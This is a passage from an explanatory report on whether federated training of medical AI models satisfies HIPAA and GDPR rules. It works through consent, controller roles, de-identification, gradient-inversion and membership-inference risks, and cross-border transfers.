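HIPAA's research conditions cover both using and disclosing protected health information, and analysing records inside a hospital counts as use. A hospital that joins a federation to build a publishable model therefore needs authorisation, a waiver or another legal basis for the training, even if no records leave the building. Federation avoids disclosure as long as the model updates the hospital shares are not protected health information.

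A narrower provision lets researchers look at records without a waiver to plan a study, for example to count how many patients had a certain infection, but they must not remove any protected health information. Kirchner, writing on the legal site JD Supra, notes that downloading or copying counts as removal, but secure remote access does not necessarily. Organisers planning a federation can use this provision to check whether each hospital has enough cases. It does not cover training the model, which is the study itself.

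### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to any "processing" of personal data, which includes storing, retrieving, using and sending data. Pseudonymised data, which someone can link to a person using separately held information such as a key, usually count as personal data too. A hospital that trains a model on its patients' records is processing personal data even if it has replaced names with codes.

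The hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6. Public hospitals and universities often rely on a task in the public interest. Private organisations may rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against those of patients. Because health data are sensitive, the hospital must also meet a condition in Article 9, such as explicit consent or scientific research under an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects patients' rights. A company that describes its product development as research still needs such a law to meet the research condition.

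The GDPR does not require patient consent for all research, though some countries generally do. Malpetti and colleagues include consent from all patients in their checklist for a biomedical federation. If a hospital relies on consent, patients can withdraw it, so the hospital needs a way to leave their records out of later training.

Article 89 of the GDPR sets safeguards for research. Researchers must use no more data than they need, pseudonymise them if the study can still work that way, and use data that no longer identify anyone if those would be enough. The GDPR treats research under these safeguards as compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the records. National laws can also limit patients' rights to see or correct their data, or to object to their use, where those rights would seriously hinder a study.

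Before using health data on a large scale, a hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the planned processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the data protection regulator before starting. Jacquemin expects most federated projects to be subject to the full range of GDPR duties, including these assessments.

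EU countries can add their own conditions for health data, and they have done so in different ways:

- Ireland generally requires explicit consent for health research, unless a national committee decides that the public interest in a study significantly outweighs the need for it. Amendments in 2021 relaxed this for some low-risk reviews of existing records.
- France lets researchers reuse coded records without consent if they follow a standard method from its regulator, CNIL, inform the patients and let them object. Other projects need CNIL's authorisation.
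- Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals use their own treatment records for research without consent. It generally forbids them to pass personal data to third parties on that basis, although publicly funded networks of hospitals can apply for approval to use data jointly.

The German law is good evidence for the advocates' premise. Under the Act, a German hospital could train a model on its own patients' records, but would need consent or another legal ground to send them to a shared database. Irish law offers much less support, since its consent requirement also applies to research inside the hospital.

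Permission for local training also has limits of time, place and purpose. Zhang and colleagues argue that computing on records at an unapproved institution, after an approval has expired, or for another purpose is unauthorised processing under both the GDPR and HIPAA, even if the records never move. In their example, an ethics approval expires halfway through a study, but the hospital's computer may keep contributing to the model without anyone noticing, which could invalidate the results.

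One research team built a platform that checks each hospital's approvals while the study runs, does not proceed if information is missing, and keeps signed logs. The team installed it at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, and the checks worked on the institutions' own networks. The accuracy test, on blood counts from 35,315 people, used a simulated federation. Such controls seem to be rare, as an earlier review by the same team found that 87 of 89 federated methods for healthcare had no way to verify the identity of participating computers.

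### Who is responsible in a federation

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Parties that make these decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree on how to divide their duties, such as informing patients, but a patient can exercise rights against any of them. If several are responsible for the same harm, the patient can claim full compensation from any one of them.

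Malpetti and colleagues treat the hospitals in a federation as controllers, and the servers and computing facilities as processors. Jacquemin is more cautious, treating a cloud provider as a processor if it only supplies computing, and a consortium as a controller or joint controller if it sets the research goals. The body that runs the coordinating server could be any of the three, depending on what it decides.

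The organization that combines the updates can therefore have different legal roles in two federations with identical software. If four hospitals choose the disease, the data and the model, and pay a university's computing department to combine the updates as they instruct, the department is at most a processor. It may not even be that if the updates are not personal data. If a company instead designs the model, specifies which patients to include, recruits the hospitals and keeps the result, it looks much more like a joint controller.

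An AI company may share legal responsibility for processing patients' records even if it never sees them. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held a German education company jointly responsible with Facebook for processing the data of visitors to its Facebook page, although it received only anonymous statistics about them. The court's reasons included the education company's ability to choose the criteria for those statistics. An AI company that specifies which patients' records to train on is doing something comparable. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the court limited joint responsibility to the operations that a party helps to determine, so a hospital would not automatically answer for everything the AI company later did with the finished model.

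Under HIPAA, which has no joint controllers, the main question is who handles protected health information for whom. A cloud company that stores this information for a hospital is a business associate, even if the data are encrypted and the company has no key. The operator of a coordinating server handles no protected health information if the updates it receives don't qualify as such. But if the operator's engineers can see patient records while fixing software on a hospital's computer, the hospital will probably need a business associate contract with the operator.

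### Four hospitals and a sepsis model

Suppose four independent US hospitals want a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before the signs become obvious. They plan to train it on vital signs, laboratory results and treatment times from past admissions, and to publish their findings. A university will run either the central database or the coordinating server.

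| Step in the US | Pool identifiable records | Pool a limited data set | Federate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA permission | Waiver from a review board | Data use agreement between each hospital and the university | Waiver, or a data use agreement for a limited data set that stays at the hospital |
| Common Rule, if the study has federal funding | Review, or a finding that the study is exempt | Often outside the rule if the university has no key to identities | Review or exemption for the work at each hospital |
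| Other contracts | Transfer and security terms | Few, since the data use agreements can cover most terms | Consortium agreement, plus business associate contracts with vendors that can see records |
| List of disclosures for patients | Required | Not required | Not required if the updates are not protected health information |
| Work at each hospital | Export the records | Remove direct identifiers and export the rest | Prepare the data, install the training software and keep it running |

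Pooling a limited data set takes the least legal work. The hospitals can use one template for all four data use agreements, and they need no waiver. Pooling identifiable records would be hard to justify, because a board would want to know why a sepsis model needs patients' names. The limited data set keeps the dates of tests and treatments, which the model does need. It works less well for doctors' notes, because names and addresses can appear anywhere in them and the hospitals would have to find and remove every one. Federation has a clearer advantage for notes, because they can stay at each hospital.

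If the hospitals wanted the model only for their own wards and had no plans to publish, they could treat the project as health care operations. They could then hire a business associate to combine their records without needing a waiver or a review board.

In Europe, what hospitals may do with records depends on which countries they are in. Suppose two of the hospitals are in France, one in Germany and one in Ireland. The GDPR has no category like the limited data set, so the nearest equivalent is a pool of pseudonymised records.

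| Step in the EU | Pool identifiable records | Pool pseudonymised records | Federate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and Article 9 condition | Hospitals and university | Hospitals and, in most cases, university | Hospitals, and the university if it is a joint controller or receives personal data |
| France | CNIL authorisation | CNIL's standard method if the study fits it, otherwise authorisation | Same as for pseudonymised records |
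| Germany | Consent or another legal ground for passing on records | Same, or approval for a publicly funded network | The hospital's own use under the 2024 Act |
| Ireland | Consent or the national committee's decision | Same | Same, unless the study qualifies as a low-risk review of records |
| Ethics approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes, including the central database | Yes, including the central database | Yes, including the updates and the server |
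| Agreements on roles | Joint controller arrangement or processor contracts | Same | Same, plus rules for software and access at each site |

Pooling identifiable records is even harder to defend here, since Article 89 calls for pseudonymisation where the study can be done that way. Of the other two options, federation avoids both the central copy and the German hospital's difficulty in passing on its records. It still requires legal bases, ethics approvals and impact assessments, and most of the Irish and French requirements still apply. It also requires agreements on who may install software, start a training run or see an update.

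Federated learning may not reduce contracting as much as it appears to. Malpetti and colleagues observe that federations' agreements often permit sharing private information anyway, in case the model's parameters reveal some. As a precaution, they also recommend a data-sharing agreement across the whole consortium to settle who is responsible for any breach. Whether the records are pooled or federated, the participants still have to negotiate who owns the model, and the same medical device rules apply once hospitals want to use it on patients.

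### Large pooled databases

HIPAA allows hospitals to pool records on a large scale, as they did in the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which the NIH set up in 2020. Hospitals and universities signed agreements to transfer limited data sets to the NIH, and many relied on a single review protocol at Johns Hopkins University. Outside researchers apply for access, and their institutions sign data use agreements. The researchers then analyse the records in a secure environment without downloading them. N3C opened to researchers within months of its launch, and by 2024 it held records from more than 80 institutions on over 20 million people.

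Cosmos is much larger. It belongs to Epic, the leading US supplier of hospital record software, and combines records from customers that agree to take part. Epic describes it as a limited data set under HIPAA. By 2025 it had about 300 million patient records from 310 health systems. That year Epic and its research partners trained a family of models on the pooled records of 118 million patients to predict what would happen to a patient next, such as a new diagnosis or a return to hospital. They used records from far more hospitals than the sepsis project would have.

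Europe also has large pooled collections, but they tend to rest on specific national laws. France's national health data system, for example, links insurance claims and hospital stays for nearly the whole population under a statute written for the purpose. A group of hospitals that wants to do research together can't create that kind of legal basis itself.

### When lawful pooling is still too slow or risky

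Advocates of federation can accept all of this and still argue that pooling is often a bad option. HIPAA permits hospitals to share records for research but does not require it. Each hospital's lawyers can take months over a data use agreement, or refuse to sign. N3C had the NIH's backing and the urgency of a pandemic. Cosmos is open only to organisations that use Epic's software, and they depend on Epic to run it. Hospitals with different software and no powerful sponsor would have to organise a pooled database themselves.

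A central database also exposes more people in a single breach. In 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, and the breach affected about 190 million people. The stolen files did not come from a research database, and they held identifiers that a limited data set would leave out. But a thief who breaks into one hospital in a federation gets only that hospital's records. Federation avoids creating another copy of records that hospitals already hold and have to protect, though it adds training software that an attacker might exploit.

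The argument for federation based on risk is stronger than the one based on speed. In the US sepsis example, federation needs at least as much paperwork as pooling a limited data set, and more technical work. It can save time where the law treats using records very differently from passing them on, as Germany's does, or where a hospital will not release its records under any agreement. In the second case, the obstacle is the hospital's own policy, which it could change without a new law.

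## Whether model updates and trained models count as patient data

A model update can contain one patient's record in a form that anyone could recover with simple arithmetic, or it can blend thousands of records so thoroughly that no known method separates them. The second premise of the argument for federation, that updates are not patient data, holds for only some federations, depending on how many patients contributed to the update, who receives it and how the developers built the model. The answer can also differ between HIPAA and the GDPR.

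### Recovering a record from a gradient

Logistic regression is a simple model that hospitals often use to estimate risk. It multiplies each feature of a patient, such as age, by a parameter, adds up the results along with a constant (the intercept), and converts the total into a probability. When a site trains on one patient, the gradients are

$$g_j = (p - y)\,x_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_0 = p - y$$

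where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not, $x_j$ is the patient's value for feature $j$, and $g_0$ is the gradient for the intercept. The difference $p - y$ is the model's error.

Suppose the patient is 71 and has a creatinine level of 2.3, which suggests poor kidney function. The model predicted a 60% risk of death and the patient died, so the error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The site sends −28.4 for age, −0.92 for creatinine and −0.4 for the intercept. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 71 and 2.3. The minus sign also shows that the patient died, since the error is negative only when the outcome occurred. Developers usually rescale features before training, but anyone who knows the scaling can reverse it.

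Now suppose the site adds a second patient who also died, aged 50 with a creatinine of 1.0, and the model's error on this patient is −0.1. The gradients add up to −33.4, −1.02 and −0.5. The same division gives an age of 66.8 and a creatinine of 2.04, which describe neither patient. For any number of patients, the division gives

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i\,x_{ij}}{\sum_i e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the error on patient $i$. This is an average in which the patients the model got most wrong count most. It can even be absurd. If the second patient had survived and the error had been +0.3, the result would have been an age of 134. An attacker with three numbers cannot work out two ages, two creatinine levels and two errors.

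Neural networks give the attacker many more numbers to work with. The first layer of a network for tables of patient data may have hundreds of units, each with its own parameters and each responding to only some of the patients. If a unit responds to just one patient in the batch, dividing its gradients recovers that patient's record exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) extended this method in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. They subtracted each recovered record from the other units' gradients, which left some of those units with only one record, and repeated the process. A server that only observed the training recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, and every record in a batch of 64 from a table. A server that tampered with the model recovered over 90% of batches of several hundred. The method also lets the attacker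 check that a recovered record is genuine without seeing the original.

The attack needs a network whose first layer connects every input to every unit, and most image models don't have such a first layer. It also needs an update from a single training step. The hospital with 1,000 patients in the earlier example takes 100 steps per round and reports only the total change, so the division no longer works directly. A clinic whose patients all fit into one batch is much more exposed if it makes one pass per round, because it then takes only a single step.

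### Rebuilding scans and reports

With most image models, attackers have to reconstruct the picture gradually. They start with random noise, calculate the update it would produce, and adjust the pixels to bring that update closer to the real one. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five modern image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per update and the correct label known. Only one model leaked a recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that picture almost to noise. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) also found that larger batches and higher resolution weaken these attacks, and that resolution matters more.

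These results are less reassuring for hospitals than they look. Valadi and colleagues tested each set-up on a single target image. They warn that common medical imaging models, often small and low-resolution, resemble the ones they managed to attack. They also excluded attackers who already know what the images should look like. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes how an attacker can get that knowledge from an image generator trained on public data. The generator confines the search to plausible pictures. Five of the seven researchers on the Valadi study work for Scaleout Systems, a company that sells federated learning software.

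Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*. Their model turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, which can spare radiotherapy patients a second scan. Four centres trained it on data from 79 patients, and a fifth tested it on data from 23. Even when each update came from a single image slice, the attack recovered only the rough shape of the head, with no clinically identifiable detail.

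Text can be easier to recover, because every word comes from a fixed vocabulary and an attacker can replace an approximate result with the nearest real word. Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, simulated six sites training a language model on public, de-identified reports. A malicious server rebuilt 31–44% of passages exactly, from batches of 64 to 256 passages. This was a deliberate worst case in which the server had secretly added a component to the model before sending it out, and nobody used secure aggregation, differential privacy or any other defence. The component made the model about 1.4% larger, so a hospital that compared the model with a published reference copy would have noticed. In the published version, the researchers defend the worst case as appropriate for international federations, where oversight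 may be inconsistent.

### Telling whether a patient was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's record tries to find out whether a hospital trained a model on it. This can be harmful if everyone in the training data has the same condition. For example, if a model was trained only on people with HIV, finding out that a patient's record was used reveals that patient's diagnosis.

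Raggio and colleagues found their federation highly vulnerable to it. For each pair of scans, their simulated attacker calculated the update the pair would produce and compared its direction with that of each hospital's update. The attack scored an AUROC of 0.92–0.99 across the four hospitals, where 0.5 is chance. But the attacker needed the patient's actual MRI and CT scans. Few outsiders would have both, and those who did would probably already know that the patient had been treated for a brain condition.

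*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that researchers overstate the threat. Attacks work well against overfitted models, which fit their training records much better than new ones, but less well against models that generalise well. They also rarely give a definite answer. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which tests large models trained on health records, distinguishes attacks by what the attacker must already know. An attack that requires much of a patient's history reveals little new to the attacker, so it is far less worrying than one that requires only a single rare diagnosis.

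Average scores can hide the risk to unusual patients, though. An attack that does little better than chance overall may still give near-certain results for a few people whose records stand out. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) therefore favours measuring how many training records an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. Patients with rare diseases, whom federation is supposed to help in particular, are among those most likely to stand out.

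### What secure aggregation and added noise prevent, and what they cost

Raggio and colleagues found that secure aggregation, which hides each site's update inside the total, lowered the membership attack's score to between 0.46 and 0.56 at three hospitals and to 0.23 at the fourth, with almost no change in image quality. They treat all four scores as close to chance. The 0.23 is odd, because an attacker who knew to reverse the ranking would score 0.77, but that hospital had only 15 patients, so the result may be a fluke.

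The main drawback of ordinary secure aggregation was that it removed a way to guard against bad data. When Raggio and colleagues replaced the scans at the largest hospital with pure noise, the average error at the other three training hospitals rose from between 87 and 119 units on the CT density scale to at least 740. Taking the median of the hospitals' updates instead of the average kept the error between 85 and 127. But a server needs the separate updates to find their median, and ordinary secure aggregation reveals only their sum.

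Unlike secure aggregation, differential privacy also protects the finished model. It does this by adding noise, and small sites need more of it. One patient can shift an average of $n$ values between 0 and 1 by at most $1/n$, which is 0.02 for a site with 50 patients and 0.001 for a site with 1,000. The noise has to mask that shift, so the smaller site needs 20 times as much for the same epsilon. Combining the two techniques reduces this disadvantage, because the sites can split the noise needed to protect their total.

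The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a 2025 contest that tested noise as a privacy protection in an extreme case. Four sites trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants per plant, with so few plants that the models overfitted badly. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that won the contest's two easier rounds. The attacker, who controlled the server and had help from one site, tried to identify which site, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. Random guessing would have been right about 26% of the time.

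| Noise | Records the attack placed correctly | Training records found at one site, with at most 1% false alarms | Accuracy of a model trained with this noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 12 of 13 | About 93% |
| Epsilon of 200 | 38% | 4 of 13 | 80–85% |
| Epsilon of 10 | 25% | 0 of 13 | 16–47% |

The third column shows the better of two attacks, and the last column comes from separate training runs with fewer passes through the data. At an epsilon of 10, the noise stopped the attack but also left the model almost useless. At 200, the model worked, but some plants were still identifiable. The test used data from soybeans rather than patients, and the contest's long training made overfitting worse than usual. The medical models that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed mostly still worked at an epsilon near 10. But a dataset of a few dozen patients with a rare genetic disease, each with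 thousands of gene variants, is more like the soybean data than like a large collection of chest X-rays.

Limiting how much any one patient can influence a model also limits what the model can learn from an unusual patient. Developers of biomedical models therefore sometimes leave out the noise that would help protect privacy. For example, *FPLIER* (2026) relied on secure aggregation and used experiments to find settings that seemed safe.

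### HIPAA's two ways to de-identify data

HIPAA protects health information only if it identifies a patient or there is a reasonable basis to believe someone could use it to identify one. The rules offer hospitals two ways to show that data are not identifiable. Neither mentions models or gradients, so hospitals have to apply rules that HHS wrote for patient records.

Under the safe harbor method, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, addresses, phone and record numbers, fingerprints, full-face photographs, dates more precise than the year, ages over 89, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what is left. HHS interprets this narrowly. A hospital does not acquire actual knowledge just by learning of studies about re-identification methods, so one that has read about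 gradient attacks can still use the safe harbor.

In the worked example, an age of 71 and a creatinine of 2.3 are not on the method's list, so even a perfect reconstruction would produce data that the hospital could have released anyway. If the patient were 93, the division would recover an age that the hospital should have removed. Under this method, therefore, the data the hospital puts into the model matters most.

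Expert determination is more flexible. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient, from the data alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is "very small". The expert must document the methods and results. HHS has set no numerical threshold for "very small". An expert could consider the batch size, the number of training steps, the model's design, and results from attacks like those above. Because the test concerns the anticipated recipient, the expert can also consider controls on that recipient.

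### When data are anonymous under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person from them by any means reasonably likely to be used. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero. The GDPR has no list of identifiers that hospitals can remove to meet this test.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that whether coded data are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient can identify the people they describe. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names and kept the key. The SRB still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because the data were personal in the SRB's hands when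 it collected them. By the same reasoning, a hospital may have to tell patients that it sends model updates to a coordinating server, even if the server's operator could never identify the patients.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the EU's national regulators, had already rejected the view that AI models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the chances of extracting that data from the model and of obtaining it through queries, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. The EDPB expects developers to document how they reduced these risks and how the model withstood attacks.

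The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it published for consultation in July, apply to all kinds of data and set out three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the data to other data about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own record and could affect their rights or interests.

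Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate whether the failure could allow someone to be identified.

Under the draft, a technique that identifies even one person in a large dataset makes the whole dataset personal, unless the organisation can separate out the affected part. The draft does not count a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition, and such a contract can only supplement technical measures. If a company handles data on a hospital's behalf, the EDPB judges whether the data are personal from the hospital's position, but if an independent research institute receives coded records for its own purposes, it does so from the institute's position.

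### One hospital's update

Suppose the hospitals in the earlier sepsis example send their updates to a university without secure aggregation. In the United States, they can make the safe harbor easier to meet by replacing test dates with the number of hours since admission and grouping all patients aged 90 or over. An update can't reveal listed identifiers that were left out of the training data. Doctors' notes are harder to clean, and a model trained on them would probably need an expert's assessment. A model trained on head scans might need one too, because software can sometimes reconstruct a face from a scan.

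The GDPR is stricter. A gradient from one patient fails the first criterion because it contains that patient's exact combination of values. An update based on 1,000 patients and 100 training steps might pass the first criterion but fail the third, as the membership attacks suggest. Jacquemin cites recent reviewers who argue that updates from individual sites will often be personal data.

The EDPB's rule on contractors makes this more likely. If the university only combines updates as the hospitals instruct, whether the updates are personal depends on whether the hospitals can identify patients from them. A hospital has all its patients' scans, and the membership attack of Raggio and colleagues was impractical for outsiders mainly because it needed those scans. A university following the hospitals' instructions may therefore be handling personal data, while an independent one that received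 identical updates for its own research might not be. The independent university would still have to consider whether it might pass the updates to someone who could identify patients.

Hospitals would be wise to treat model updates from a single site as personal data under the GDPR unless their own tests show otherwise. In the United States, many updates from structured data could qualify as de-identified.

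### The combined update

Secure aggregation strengthens the hospitals' case, because the server receives only a total. The EDPB accepts that many re-identification techniques work less well on averages and other aggregate figures, but does not treat such figures as automatically anonymous. It gives the example of a company whose six engineers earn €550,000 in total. Anyone who knows that five of them together earn €480,000 can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

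Hospitals can do the same subtraction, even in a federation of more than two. If nine of ten hospitals shared their updates with one another, they could subtract them from the total to get the tenth hospital's update. The EDPB also warns that several aggregates from the same original data can reveal more together than separately. A federation produces a new aggregate from the same patients' data in every round, and Raggio and colleagues used 20 rounds.

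In a pilot that finished in 2023, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) considered a plan by Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital to use federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own records. But it concluded that combining the models would disclose personal data, because either provider could use membership inference or a similar attack to learn about the other's patients, although this would be cumbersome. Health records in Sweden are generally secret, so the providers would have needed a legal exception, which IMY did not assess. IMY added that its conclusion did not necessarily apply to other forms of federated learning.

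According to Valadi and colleagues, the providers did not extend the project. They think regulators can do harm by overestimating such risks as well as by underestimating them, and they report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning. *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning* tested possible solutions to the problem IMY had identified and found promise in fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting them. This would hide the updates from the server, but either provider, once able to read the combined model, could still subtract its own contribution to work out the other's.

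A federation of ten large hospitals that uses secure aggregation and trains on large batches has a much stronger case than the Swedish pair. It could reasonably argue that its combined updates are anonymous in the hands of a server operator that has no patient records and acts independently of the hospitals. If the operator acts on the hospitals' instructions, anonymity again depends on whether the hospitals could identify patients from the updates. The argument is even easier to make under HIPAA, provided that no hospital can isolate another's contribution.

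### The finished model

Many people may receive the finished model, including some unknown to the hospitals, but it usually reveals less than the updates do because it blends every hospital's data over every round. Someone with only the finished model has no separate updates to compare, so they can't use the method of the attacker in the MRI study to tell which hospital a patient's record came from. Jacquemin notes that the finished model's status under the GDPR is considerably less certain than that of the updates.

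A model is not personal data just because it makes predictions about people. In the EDPB's example, a bank learns from old loans that applicants with certain characteristics often fail to repay, then applies this to a new customer. The prediction concerns the customer, but it does not show that the old loan data relate to the customer. Likewise, a sepsis model that warns doctors about a new patient has learned a general pattern, and the warning reveals nothing about the patients whose data trained the model.

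The EDPB suggests distinguishing general patterns from leaked records by comparing what someone could infer about a person from data produced with and without that person's record. Differential privacy limits this difference, so a hospital that used it with a small epsilon would have strong evidence that its model is anonymous, although the EDPB has not said what epsilon would be enough. Without that guarantee, the hospital has to rely on attack tests, and a better attack may later succeed where the tested ones failed. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically and expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper.

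The type of model matters too. A logistic regression with 20 parameters, trained on 100,000 patients, has almost no room to store individual records. A language model with billions of parameters can memorise passages from doctors' notes and repeat them. Patients with rare diseases are harder to protect with either type of model because, as Jacquemin puts it, they cannot "hide in numbers". Under the EDPB's approach, a model would count as personal data if an attacker could extract the data of even one such patient.

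If a trained model counted as personal data, every hospital or company that held it would need a legal basis for processing it, and a patient might be able to demand erasure, which could mean retraining the model. In the United States, a hospital could be disclosing protected health information if it gave a company a model from which someone could extract identifiable notes. A company that plans to distribute a model widely therefore has more reason to accept some loss of accuracy from noise than a hospital that will use it only on its own computers.

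### The dispute over redefining personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

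The Commission presented this as a clarification that follows the Court of Justice's rulings and would give organisations more certainty. It would help an independent coordinating body that cannot identify patients, because the body could treat updates as outside the GDPR without considering whether a later recipient might have the patients' scans. Hospitals would gain less, since they can identify their own patients.

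The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. They argued that it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The part about later recipients conflicts most clearly with the EDPB's draft guidelines. Based on its reading of *EDPS v SRB*, the EDPB says in those guidelines that data become indirectly personal for an organisation that is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can identify the people.

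National governments agreed on their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The privacy campaign group noyb attacked it two days later over a separate provision on AI. In noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), Max Schrems argues that the provision would let companies use almost any personal data for AI without consent, by presuming they have a legitimate interest. The text refers to people's existing right to object, but noyb does not consider this a real safeguard because the right would apply anyway.

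That provision would matter less to hospitals than the definition of personal data, because a legitimate interest does not satisfy the separate conditions for health data in Article 9. Those conditions do not apply to a model update that is not personal data. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text before any change takes effect, so hospitals starting a federation now have to work with the existing definition.

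## What crosses a border when a model is trained in several countries

When hospitals in several countries train a model together, each hospital keeps its patient records, but in every round it sends model updates abroad and receives the combined model back. Advocates argue that nothing regulated crosses a border, because updates are not patient data. This can be true under the GDPR if the updates are anonymous. The argument is weaker under laws that regulate who can access the records, and one US rule covers even anonymised data.

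A cross-border transfer happens when someone in one country makes data available to someone in another. Sending a file is the obvious way to do this, but letting a foreign engineer log in and look at a record on screen can also count. A federation gives people abroad access to several kinds of information:

| What people abroad may receive | Why | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model updates | Sites send them to a coordinating server in another country | Anything from one patient's exact record to almost nothing |
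| Combined model | The server returns it to every site each round | Other sites' contributions, especially in a small federation |
| Remote access | Engineers install software and repair failed training runs | Whatever their login lets them see |
| Logs and error samples | Developers want to know why a run failed or which patients the model got wrong | Names, record numbers, or whole rows of data |
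| Finished model | Partners and customers use it | Any records it has memorised |

Patient data can cross a border in error logs, which are easy to overlook. If training software stops at a badly formatted entry, it may copy the patient's whole row into an error message and send it to a developer overseas. Hospitals can prevent this by filtering logs before sending them and giving developers made-up patient records for testing. Malpetti and colleagues note that outside firms with access to a federation's computers may have to sign data processing agreements.

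### The GDPR's transfer rules

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It does not define a transfer, so the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set out three conditions, all of which must be met:

1. The GDPR applies to the exporter, a controller or processor, for the processing in question.
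2. The exporter sends personal data to another controller or processor, the importer, or otherwise makes the data available to it.
3. The importer is in a country outside the area, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it there.

Remote access from abroad can meet the second condition even if the person only views the data on a screen to fix a fault. Access by a hospital employee who reads records while travelling does not meet it, because the employee is not a separate controller or processor. The EDPB adds that the hospital must still deal with any extra risk in the other country, such as government access to the data.

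Suppose a hospital in Munich trains a model with one in Boston, and a Boston university runs the server. If Munich's updates are personal data, sending them to the university is a transfer. Moving the server to Munich might not avoid a transfer. The server would still send the combined model to Boston after each round, and the Boston hospital could subtract its own contribution to work out Munich's.

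The simplest legal ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have such decisions, while China and India do not. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers only organisations that join the Data Privacy Framework. Many non-profit hospitals and public universities cannot join, because members must be under the authority of one of two US regulators that mainly oversee businesses.

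Without an adequacy decision, most exporters use standard contractual clauses, a template contract from the European Commission that binds the importer to European safeguards. In its 2020 *Schrems II* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an earlier EU-US arrangement because US surveillance law allowed too much access to Europeans' data and gave them no effective remedy in court. The court upheld the clauses, but exporters must now check whether the destination country's law undermines them. If it does, they must add safeguards that make protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, or stop the transfer.

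Federation has an advantage here even if the updates are personal data. In its recommendations after *Schrems II*, the EDPB accepted some technical safeguards as effective, including splitting data among several parties so that none can read it alone. Secure aggregation works on a similar principle. The EDPB could find no effective safeguard when a foreign cloud company needs readable data and its government has excessive powers to demand it. A pooled database in such a cloud would therefore be much harder to justify than a federation whose server receives only masked updates.

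The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as when patients explicitly consent to a transfer after learning about its risks. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly, and a federation that exchanges updates hundreds of times would struggle to rely on them. If the updates are anonymous for everyone who receives them, as they might be in a large federation with secure aggregation, the recipients need no transfer safeguards.

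The transfer rules do not apply between EU countries, but national law can still prevent hospitals from exchanging updates. *Balancing clinical relevance, legal boundaries, and technological solutions*, a legal analysis of Swedish health records, concludes that regional healthcare providers may use federated learning for quality assurance only if the dataset contains no personal data. Each project needs its own assessment, and it is unclear whether the data would still be clinically useful once all personal data is removed. The analysis covers only providers within Sweden.

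### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

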